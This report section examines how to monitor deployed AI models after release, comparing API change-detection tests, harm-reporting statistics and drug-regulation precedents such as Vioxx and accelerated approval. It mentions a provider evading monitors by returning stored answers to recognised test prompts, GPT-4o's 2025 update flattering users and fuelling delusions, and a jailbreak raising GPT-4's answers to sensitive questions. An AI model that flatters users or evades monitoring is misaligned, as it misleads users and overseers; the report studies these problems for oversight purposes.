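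### Cheaper tests for constant monitoring

Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it might write, and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. To test whether a model has changed, Chauvin and colleagues send it the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from repeated requests. The choice of prompt hardly matters, because retraining usually changes all the weights. The test can often detect one step of retraining on one example.

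Most services don't return probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) work around this by searching for short prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same token every time. On a tied prompt it alternates between the two, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie.

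The researchers send five of these prompts three times each. If a model chooses evenly between two tokens, all three answers to one prompt will match a quarter of the time, so a test with one prompt would produce frequent false alarms. All five prompts would each get three matching answers only about once in a thousand checks. When the researchers monitored commercial services, they also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

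The table compares the three methods. Its accuracy figures come from a benchmark that the same French researchers built from slightly altered models, and their own methods do best on it. Each figure is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What the API must return | Accuracy on small changes | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Result on commercial services |
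|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of answers | Text | 0.67 | $146 | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights |
| Tracking token probabilities | Probabilities, which 23% of services offer | 0.92 | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 services in over four months |
| Five tied prompts | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 | 8 of 53 changed in 23 days |

The results on commercial services are harder to verify than the benchmark scores, because nobody outside the companies knows which models actually changed. One of the eight changes matched a public change log, which showed that Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. The researchers who tracked probabilities asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes, and 34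 of the 37 suspected changes were to models whose weights are public.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could learn to recognise the monitoring prompts and return stored answers. A more likely problem is that these tests use very short prompts, which are good at detecting changes to the weights but poor at detecting many system-layer changes. For example, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, the reply to the prompt "x" would have stayed the same, because that classifier blocks only certain questions.

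API tests also don't reveal how the chatbot behaves for its users. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. When the researchers retested one GPT-5 alias two months later, its behaviour had changed from mostly harmful to mostly helpful. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations.

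### How many prompts it takes to measure a rise in harm

Detecting a change doesn't show whether it is dangerous. An alarm could mean that the provider has moved the model to different chips, or that someone has tampered with it. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between how far a model was from the original and how much its coding accuracy differed. A cheap detector is therefore most useful for deciding when to run a larger safety test. Abraham and Bucknall propose a behavioural-drift trigger, which would need one of these detectors, and a capability trigger, which would need the safety test.

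The safety test has to be large because serious failures are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in answer to 2 per cent of a set of test prompts, and a regulator wants to know if a new version does so 4 per cent of the time. The regulator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of spotting a real rise of that size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of prompts needed for each version is

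n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of spotting the rise. With the rates filled in, this is

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The regulator needs about 1,140 prompts for each version, which is practical if another AI model grades the answers. But detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent takes about 11,700 prompts for each version. The rarest and most serious failures, which regulators care about most, are the hardest to measure this way.

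Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same rule in another form: a test reliably detects only changes of at least 2.8 standard errors. His 35-question test of harmful requests would not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points. Rewording questions adds less information than asking new ones. If a model's answers to different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, then 190 questions in six wordings each (1,140 prompts) provide only about as much information as 330 separate questions.

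Kaplan also recommends comparing a model with itself before comparing two versions. The difference should be about zero, and if it isn't, the test is unreliable. Many studies report a failure rate for each version without showing how much the rate would vary between two runs of an unchanged model.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of model drift, shows how easily a real change can lead to the wrong conclusion. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The snapshots had different names, so the researchers already knew that OpenAI had changed the models and wanted to know how.

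One of the study's tests required models to say whether a number was prime. The first version of the study attracted wide attention, and Confino (2023), in the Fortune article *Over just a few months…*, reported that ChatGPT's success rate on this test had fallen from 98 to 2 per cent. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, though neither could do the mathematics.

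*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, reports a test using 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The reply concluded that all four models were about equally bad at the task and that only the guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes of their own to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by less, from 84 to 51 per cent. The March version still scored much higher, probably because the revised study and its critics chose different numbers. The critics used products of two primes with no factor below 30. The revised study drew from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, half of which are even and easy to rule out. GPT-4 had also stopped working through the problem step by step when asked to. The study therefore shows a change that would matter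 to users, but one that is smaller than the headline result and different from it.

The coding test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 per cent, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. After the researchers removed the extra text, the share that worked rose from 52 to 70 per cent. GPT-4 had become better at coding, but software that ran its output directly would have broken.

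The reply explains such results by separating capability from behaviour. In this view, a model gains its abilities in pre-training, and later fine-tuning mostly changes which of them it shows. That distinction is less reliable now than in 2023. DeepSeek's July 2026 Flash update, for example, greatly improved the model's abilities through post-training alone. An assessor can no longer assume that a model with the same pre-training has the same dangerous abilities.

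A change in a model's behaviour can matter as much to a risk determination as a change in its ability. The same study found that GPT-4 directly answered 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June. When the researchers added a well-known jailbreak, it answered 78 per cent in March and 31 per cent in June. Someone who had judged GPT-4 too risky in March would have had good reason to reassess it in June.

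That July, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse, but outside researchers could only speculate about the causes, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison doubted that GPT-4 was in decline and suggested that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

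### Changes that a model's answers can hide

Even a large, careful test can miss a dangerous change if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan retrained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. He then asked it about other matters, such as whether it would take resources it did not need. When the model reasoned before answering, he could not distinguish it from a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than the copy's. On new medical questions, it gave harmful advice 2 per cent of the time with reasoning and 42 per cent without.

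Many companies shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its safety test but behave much worse in their products. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. His evidence comes from two small models that he altered on purpose, and a provider's ordinary updates may not have this effect.

Kaplan also measured the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. These shifted steadily as the harmful share of the training data rose, even while the answers it gave with reasoning stayed the same. The method requires access to the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

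### Public verification and confidential access for regulators

The Scorecard covers only what the public can check. A regulator with the power to inspect a developer could see much more, including internal version records, the dates of each change and the weights, so it might be able to verify changes that the public cannot.

An inspector would still need to check confidential records against the product on sale, and could adapt the method of Gao and colleagues to do so. The developer would give the inspector access to a preserved copy of the system it assessed, including its filters and system prompt. The inspector would collect answers from that copy, buy ordinary access to the public product anonymously, and test whether the two samples differ. This would work for a closed model because the test needs only answers. The inspector would have to repeat it with different reasoning settings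 and in both the chatbot and the API. Small differences in hardware or numerical precision could cause alarms that the developer would then have to explain.

Researchers, regulators in countries without the power to demand records, and companies that build on someone else's model need public information about model changes, because an inspector's files are confidential. A recruitment company whose screening tool runs on such a model, for example, needs to know right away when the model changes. But publishing everything would be risky, because the exact rules of a safety filter would also help people who want to get past it.

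A developer could avoid most of that cost by publishing a dated hash of each snapshot, system prompt and classifier, and showing the files only to the regulator. Customers could then see when something had changed, and an inspector could later confirm that the developer had handed over the right files. Customers would still have to run their own tests, or wait for the regulator's, to find out whether the change had made the product more dangerous.

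## Whether surveillance finds harm in time

Even if every report of harm came with a version number, it might arrive too late to be useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek each replaced their main models about every 60 days in 2026. Monitoring can correct a risk determination only if someone notices a harm, confirms it and acts while the version that caused it is still in use, or if the finding also applies to the version that replaced it. Drug regulators have the longest record of how long these steps take.

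### How long drugs take to show their harms

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (abstract reprinted by katheride in *Hot Topics*, a college library's research blog). By February 2017 the agency had added 61 boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, and issued 59 safety communications, and three drugs had left the market for safety reasons. These events affected 71 drugs, about one in three. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. An AI developer that releases a model every 60 days would release about 25 versions in that time.

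Drugs given accelerated approval, which the FDA grants early on limited evidence, had such events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety actions on 36 of them, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. These actions include ordinary new label warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so the two medians are not directly comparable.

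Both figures run until the regulator acted, so they combine the time taken to notice a harm with the time taken to decide what to do. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured these separately. They listed medicines that at least one country had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, and searched for the earliest published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to that report was four years, and the median time from the report to the first withdrawal was three years. First reports came sooner for newer drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals.

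Three years may be less slow than it sounds, because the study includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. A regulator reading the first report could not know whether it was right, and many first reports about other drugs must have been false alarms. The evidence was often thin even just before withdrawal, when the best available was a set of case reports in 71 per cent of cases. Of the drugs studied, 39 per cent left the market in only one country.

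Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. The median was lower, but still 85 per cent, in studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

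### What settled the case against Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials without any sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). In June 2000 the agency received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, mainly for their effects on stomach ulcers. Vioxx caused fewer ulcers, but 0.5 per cent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen.

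That could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and the early interpretation favoured the second explanation. The FDA's advisers discussed the trial in February 2001, but the label didn't include the new information until April 2002, 22 months after the agency had received it.

APPROVe, the trial that settled the question, was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. The other decisive trial had also been set up to study something other than heart risk. APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, which could not have protected anyone's heart. Among its 2,586 patients, *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 events caused by blood clots on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. The difference appeared only after 18 months of continuous treatment, so a one-year trial would have missed it. Merck withdrew the drug on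 30 September 2004, five years and four months after its approval.

Reports from doctors and patients contributed very little to detecting the heart attack risk of Vioxx. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, looked back at the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions. The first report of a heart attack that named Vioxx as the suspect arrived in late 2003, and the statistical signal appeared in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports. About 93 per cent concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the danger was publicly known.

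Health records would have revealed the risk sooner. Patadia and colleagues found a strong association by the third quarter of 2000 in European databases covering 30 million people. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, went back through British family doctors' records to see when the risk would have become visible. It took three years when they compared patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, but two years when they compared each patient's last three months with that patient's own earlier months.

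These replays make the method look better than it is, because the researchers already knew which drug and which harm to examine. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for other differences between people who took Vioxx and those who did not, and they estimate that waiting for data could add six months to a year. The self-comparison in the British study is also sensitive to prescribing trends, because a drug that is becoming more popular will look more dangerous. Even so, a system like the FDA's Sentinel might have cut the delay by two years or more, though an AI model goes through about 12 versions in two years.

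### Reports and recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

AI-enabled medical devices are a closer comparison to chatbots than drugs are, and American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of the reports, and most involved just two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues warn that this does not show that the two were dangerous, because their makers may have been more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often each device was used.

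None of the reports gave the place where the event happened. Most did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32 per cent had no event date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general. Without a date, an investigator would struggle to work out which version of the software was used. The classification of events was also unreliable. Two reports were filed as deaths, but neither description suggested that the device was involved. A report filed as an injury, about a heart scan wrongly read as normal, described a human analyst's mistake.

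The form also does not capture some of the most important AI errors. Suppose a device estimates an 80 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because any healthy patient might have been one of the expected 20 per cent. To detect the error, someone has to compare many predictions with what later happened. The same is true of a device that works well overall but badly for one ethnic group, or one whose accuracy declines as the patients change. Doctors who find a device useless may also just stop looking at it, without anyone filing a report.

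Recall dates give a rough idea of how long surveillance takes to find faults. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, which suggests that earlier testing would have caught some of the faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, and found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. At the 2026 rate of updates, an AI model would go through more than seven versions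 in that time.

Ren and colleagues also searched for each device in the FDA's reports and in the safety notices that manufacturers publish through 18 European countries' regulators. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found nothing in either source, so an outsider following public reports would apparently have had no warning. They matched devices by name, which must have missed some matches, and a maker that discovers its own fault may recall a product before anyone complains.

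Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls. A fault quietly corrected in a company's next update would not be counted in their figures, so makers may find faults more often and sooner than the recall record suggests. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that the public record is hard to use. Device classifications lack codes specific to AI, so researchers had to pick out the relevant reports partly by hand.

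### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model praise users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI found the fault within about two days. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward that had kept the model from flattering people.

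The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and people liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. It did not announce the change beforehand because it expected users to find it subtle.

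OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Several things made this fast. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The flattery showed up in ordinary conversations, many users remembered how the model had behaved a few days earlier, and anyone could post a screenshot as evidence. OpenAI also ran every copy of the model itself, so it could replace the model everywhere at once, whereas Merck had to remove Vioxx from pharmacies.

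The A/B test is worrying because it measured whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so a monitoring system built on the same ratings would have recorded an improvement. Users who complained and staff who looked at the conversations in another way raised the alarm. The test also measured only the change from the week before. Some users' delusions predated the update, so the older version was not necessarily safe either.

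In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in three days. They were fast because they were specialists attacking the product, and did not have to wait for anyone to come to harm. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes large technology companies withdrawing AI features within days of launch that summer. Such cases show that a company can act quickly once it knows about a fault. They are weak evidence of how quickly companies usually find faults, because they leave out the faults nobody has noticed yet.

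The table sets these delays beside the life of an AI model.

| Case | Period measured | Length | Versions released in that time, at one every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, United States | Approval to first safety event (median) | 4.2 years | 25 |
| Cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Approval to first safety action (median) | 2.2 years | 13 |
| Withdrawn drugs launched after 1960 | First report to first withdrawal (median) | 3 years | 18 |
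| Vioxx | Approval to withdrawal | 5 years 4 months | 32 |
| Vioxx, replay of British records | Launch to visible risk | 2 to 3 years | 12 to 18 |
| Recalled AI medical devices | Authorisation to recall (median) | 458 days | 7 |
| GPT-4o update | Full release to start of withdrawal | 3 days | None |

### Harms that would take longer to show

Flattery was common, immediate and easy to recognise. Many other harms lack at least one of those features. A person may follow bad tax advice and discover the mistake a year later. If a chatbot's medical advice led slightly more people to have heart attacks, each patient's doctor would see what looked like an ordinary heart attack, as happened with Vioxx. Delusions build up slowly, and people who use a chatbot to commit crimes do not report it.

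Rare harms are slow to show even when they are immediate and obvious. Suppose a version of a model stays in use for five weeks and holds 100 million conversations, of which one in a million causes a certain serious harm. That makes 100 harmed users. If people report 6 per cent of harms, the rate implied by the median in Hazell and Shakir's review, about six reports will arrive before the developer replaces the version:

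100,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.06 = 6

Reports would come in roughly every six days. If the harm were unmistakable, such as a model giving instructions that poisoned somebody, the first report might be enough. But suppose the previous version caused the same harm half as often, and so produced three reports over its five weeks instead of six. When three are expected, chance alone produces six or more about 8 per cent of the time, so an analyst could not confidently conclude that the new version was worse. An analyst tracking 100 kinds of harm at that rate would see about eight false alarms per version. At the usual pace of Europe's drug safety committee, questioning the company and assessing its reply would take another four months, by which time the developer would have released three more versions.

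The largest services can detect far rarer harms than a hospital's chatbot or a small company's product can, because they handle many more conversations. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one conversation a week, five weeks would bring 2.5 billion conversations and about 150 reports of the same harm, or four a day. The 6 per cent reporting rate is borrowed from medicine and may be different for chatbots. Reporting a bad answer takes one click, which should raise the rate, but users who do not realise that an answer was bad will not report it.

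A developer could avoid under-reporting by running a classifier over every logged conversation. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 100,000 false alarms in the example, alongside the 100 real cases. The number of false alarms would ordinarily vary by about 300, far more than the 50 extra cases that the new version had caused. Either people would have to read the flagged conversations, about 1,000 for each real case, or the classifier would have to be much more accurate. The classifier would also miss harms that happen after the conversation ends.

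### What no reports can prove

If the harm were ten times rarer, at one in ten million, the developer would expect 0.6 reports in five weeks, and the chance of receiving none would be 55 per cent. The absence of reports would then give a regulator little reassurance that the harm was not occurring.

Statisticians use the rule of three for this. As with the clean first stage of a gradual release, N uses without a single harm make it fairly certain that the rate is below 3/N. The rule assumes that every harm comes to light. If people report only a fraction r of them, and p is the true rate of harm, the chance of receiving no reports is

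(1 − rp)^N ≈ e^(−rpN)

This falls to 5 per cent when rpN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper limit for the rate is therefore

p < 3 / (rN)

With 100 million conversations and 6 per cent reporting, the limit is 3 in 6 million, or one in two million, so as many as 50 people could have come to harm without anyone reporting it. That number depends heavily on the reporting rate, r. In the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, reporting ranged from 2 to 18 per cent, which would give limits of 150 and 17 people.

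An average can also hide a concentrated risk. If the danger falls only on people in a mental health crisis, and they account for one conversation in 1,000, then 50 unreported cases would be one in every 2,000 of their conversations. The rule also works only for harms that people can recognise from a single case. It would have been useless for Vioxx, because some patients in every trial had heart attacks and the question was whether there were too many.

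### When evidence carries over to the next version

Developers can fairly reply that these examples treat every version as a new product. If every version causes harm in one in a million conversations, ten versions a year would produce about 60 reports in total. Pooling them would reveal a persistent harm that was unclear from any one version's reports. Successive models from one company often share training data, methods and users, so many of their faults probably persist.

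Drug regulators face the same question with related molecules. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, one of a class of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, the FDA cautioned that results for one drug do not necessarily apply to others in its class. Two other drugs in the class, parecoxib and valdecoxib, also raised cardiovascular risk in trials, while the evidence on celecoxib was conflicting. The Vioxx result was a good reason to examine the other drugs, but it was not enough to show whether they were dangerous.

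Evidence of harm should carry over to a new version of a model more readily than evidence of safety. If one version has encouraged users to stop taking their medicines, assuming that the next will do so until a test shows otherwise requires little beyond the test itself. Assuming that a new version is safe because earlier ones were is riskier. OpenAI had released several major updates to GPT-4o before April 2025, but their record did not show what a new combination of rewards would do, and the company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

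A reviewer could give the old evidence partial weight. Suppose the previous version held 100 million conversations and the new one has held 20 million in its first week, with no report of some harm from either. If 6 per cent of such harms are reported, the new version's record alone puts the upper limit on the harm's rate at 2.5 per million conversations. Counting the old conversations in full lowers the limit to about 0.4, and counting each as half lowers it to 0.7. Someone has to justify the weight, which should differ from one harm to another. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, that was a good reason to discard the earlier record on medical advice, but not the record on coding mistakes.

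Testing both versions for the harm itself would best justify applying the old version's record to the new one, but rare harms require too many tests. By the formula for comparing failure rates, detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1 per million would take about 47 million prompts per version. A developer can more easily compare milder behaviour that tends to come before the harm, such as agreeing with a delusional claim, which a model may do often enough to measure with a few thousand prompts. If the rate of that behaviour has not changed, the old version's record is reasonable evidence about the new one for that harm. OpenAI had no such test for flattery in April 2025, so it could not have made this comparison, but it has since added one to its release process.

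## Whether duties set after approval are carried out

Monitoring and staged permission both let a company start selling before the evidence is complete, in return for work it promises to do later. Once the product is earning money, the company has less reason to finish that work quickly, and a bad result could force the product off the market. The European adaptive pathways pilot ended before any of its drugs reached that point. The United States has used a similar bargain, called accelerated approval, for more than thirty years.

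### Approval first, proof later

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for trials to finish. It covers drugs that treat serious diseases and improve on existing treatments. The company has to show an effect on a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better lives. The FDA then allows sales on condition that the company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. The drug gets ordinary approval if the trial succeeds, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't run it.

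The approval has no end date, so a drug stays on sale while its trial is late. It also stays on sale after a failed trial until the FDA or the company acts.

In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, against the vote of its own advisers. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) then investigated the accelerated approval programme. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), covers the 278 accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to the end of 2021. In 104 of them (37 per cent), the company had not finished its confirmatory trials. In 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its original planned completion date.

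Four companies were more than five years late, according to Medical Economics. FDAnews' *Accelerated Approval Drugs Stay on Market for Years Without Showing Benefit* reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent $23.8 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

Of the 278 accelerated approvals, 35 (13 per cent) had missed their trial dates, not more than a third as RAPS later reported. Many of the other unfinished trials were for recent approvals. The FDA granted 70 of the approvals in 2020 and 2021, according to MedPath. If none of those 70 had completed their trials by the time of the count, 34 of the 208 older approvals, or 16 per cent, still had unfinished trials.

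Some trials run very late. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, in 2009. When the agency asked its advisers in November 2023 what to do about slow trials, the company expected to finish Folotyn's in 2030.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on one trial with 463 women. Of those who took the drug, 37 per cent gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent on placebo. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a sign that fewer babies would die or become seriously ill, which the trial was too small to show.

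The confirmatory trial had already started when the FDA approved Makena, but it did not finish until 2018. American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug, so about three-quarters of the 1,708 participants came from other countries. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit. Among women on Makena, 11.0 per cent gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5 per cent on placebo. Of the babies, 5.6 per cent in the Makena group died or had serious complications, against 5.0 per cent in the placebo group. Chance could easily explain both differences.

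The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawing Makena in October 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The company had a right to a hearing, held in October 2022, where another panel voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA ended the approval in April 2023. The drug had been on sale for 12 years, and for the last four of them the evidence from the larger trial was against it.

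### Studies that companies never started

The FDA also asks companies to do further research on drugs that received ordinary rather than accelerated approval, often to look into a possible harm. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to require safety studies and to fine companies that don't carry them out.

Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues followed 614 studies that companies had agreed to or the FDA had required in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, companies had finished just over half and had not started about a fifth. In an earlier study, Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg found that by 2013 the makers of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments that came with approval.

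Some of these delays had good explanations. A better treatment can make it impossible to recruit patients for a study, and HHS OIG found that trials were delayed when one company sold a drug to another. But Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2021, concluded that "drug manufacturers face few consequences for delays," according to HCPLive.

### The 2022 reform

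Congress changed accelerated approval in December 2022, while Makena was still on sale. The FDA may now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. It must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must report progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is now illegal as well as a ground for withdrawing approval.

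The law also replaced the formal hearing with a quicker procedure, in which the company can meet senior officials, comment and appeal in writing. The FDA first used it on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug it had approved in February 2021. The drug's confirmatory trial had suggested that patients taking it were dying sooner. The agency proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024. This took seven months, compared with 30 for Makena. Pepaxto was an easier case, because its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021.

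Starting the trial before approval should help. FDA cancer specialists reported in 2022 that, among cancer uses that lost accelerated approval, withdrawal took about four years when the trial was already running at approval and more than seven when it wasn't. An early start may not be enough on its own, though, since Makena's trial was also running at approval.

It is early to judge the reform by its results. A document quoted by Friends of Cancer Research gives a median of 3.1 years for cancer trials that confirmed a benefit, so trials of drugs approved in early 2023 would typically have finished only in 2026.

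### What patients gained

Defenders of accelerated approval point out that most companies finish their trials. Trials were complete for 174 of the 278 drugs that HHS OIG counted. In January 2025, HHS OIG reported on a sample of 24 drugs and raised concerns about how the FDA had approved three of them: Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. By then Aduhelm and Makena were off the market, and the trial for Exondys 51 was late. The inspectors found no systemic problems, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025).

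When a drug works, approving it before that is proven lets patients have it sooner. For cancer drugs, waiting for proof would have delayed access by a median of about three years, and many of those patients would have died before then.

A 2024 study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff is less reassuring. It followed 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 29 had ordinary approval, 10 had been withdrawn and seven still had accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46. The FDA had granted ordinary approval to several of the others based on another surrogate measure.

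How quickly companies finish affects whether the bargain is worthwhile. Suppose half of the drugs approved early turn out to work. Each of these brings patients a benefit *b* a year for the three years gained. Each of the others costs patients *h* a year, in side effects and missed alternatives, until the FDA withdraws it after *T* years. Early approval does more good than harm overall if

3*b* > *Th*

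For early access to be justified, a good drug has to do at least 2.3 times as much good each year as a bad one does harm if bad drugs are withdrawn after seven years, but only 1.3 times as much if they are withdrawn after four. The case for early access therefore depends on the promised work being done promptly.

### Why some promises held

The overdue trials all had planned dates, so deadlines didn't make companies finish on time, but they did let HHS OIG count who was late. Fines work only if they are large enough to matter to a company with billions in sales and someone decides to impose them.

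Two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy offer the best comparison between a permission that expires and one that does not. Translarna lost its European licence, which needed yearly renewal, after disappointing studies. Exondys 51 has had accelerated approval in the United States since 2016, and more than eight years later its trial was still unfinished. The cases differ because Translarna's studies had produced results, but the European regulator only had to decline to renew, whereas the FDA would have had to start proceedings to withdraw approval.

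An expiry date doesn't seem to speed up the studies. From 2006 to 2016, the European Medicines Agency granted 30 conditional licences, which must be renewed each year. By the end of that period, eleven had become ordinary licences, after about four years on average, and the agency had revoked none. Yearly renewal helps most when a result is bad or missing and the regulator is willing to act on it.

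The FDA's new power over trials moves part of the promised work to before approval, when the company is still seeking the regulator's consent.

### Promises in AI developers' frameworks

No inspector has counted how many promises AI developers are late in keeping, and most developers' safety frameworks would make such a count difficult. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

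The median score was 21 per cent on the part of the scoring that includes safeguards and continuous monitoring. A company that matched the best score achieved by any company on each criterion would get 54 per cent, so companies could promise considerably more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

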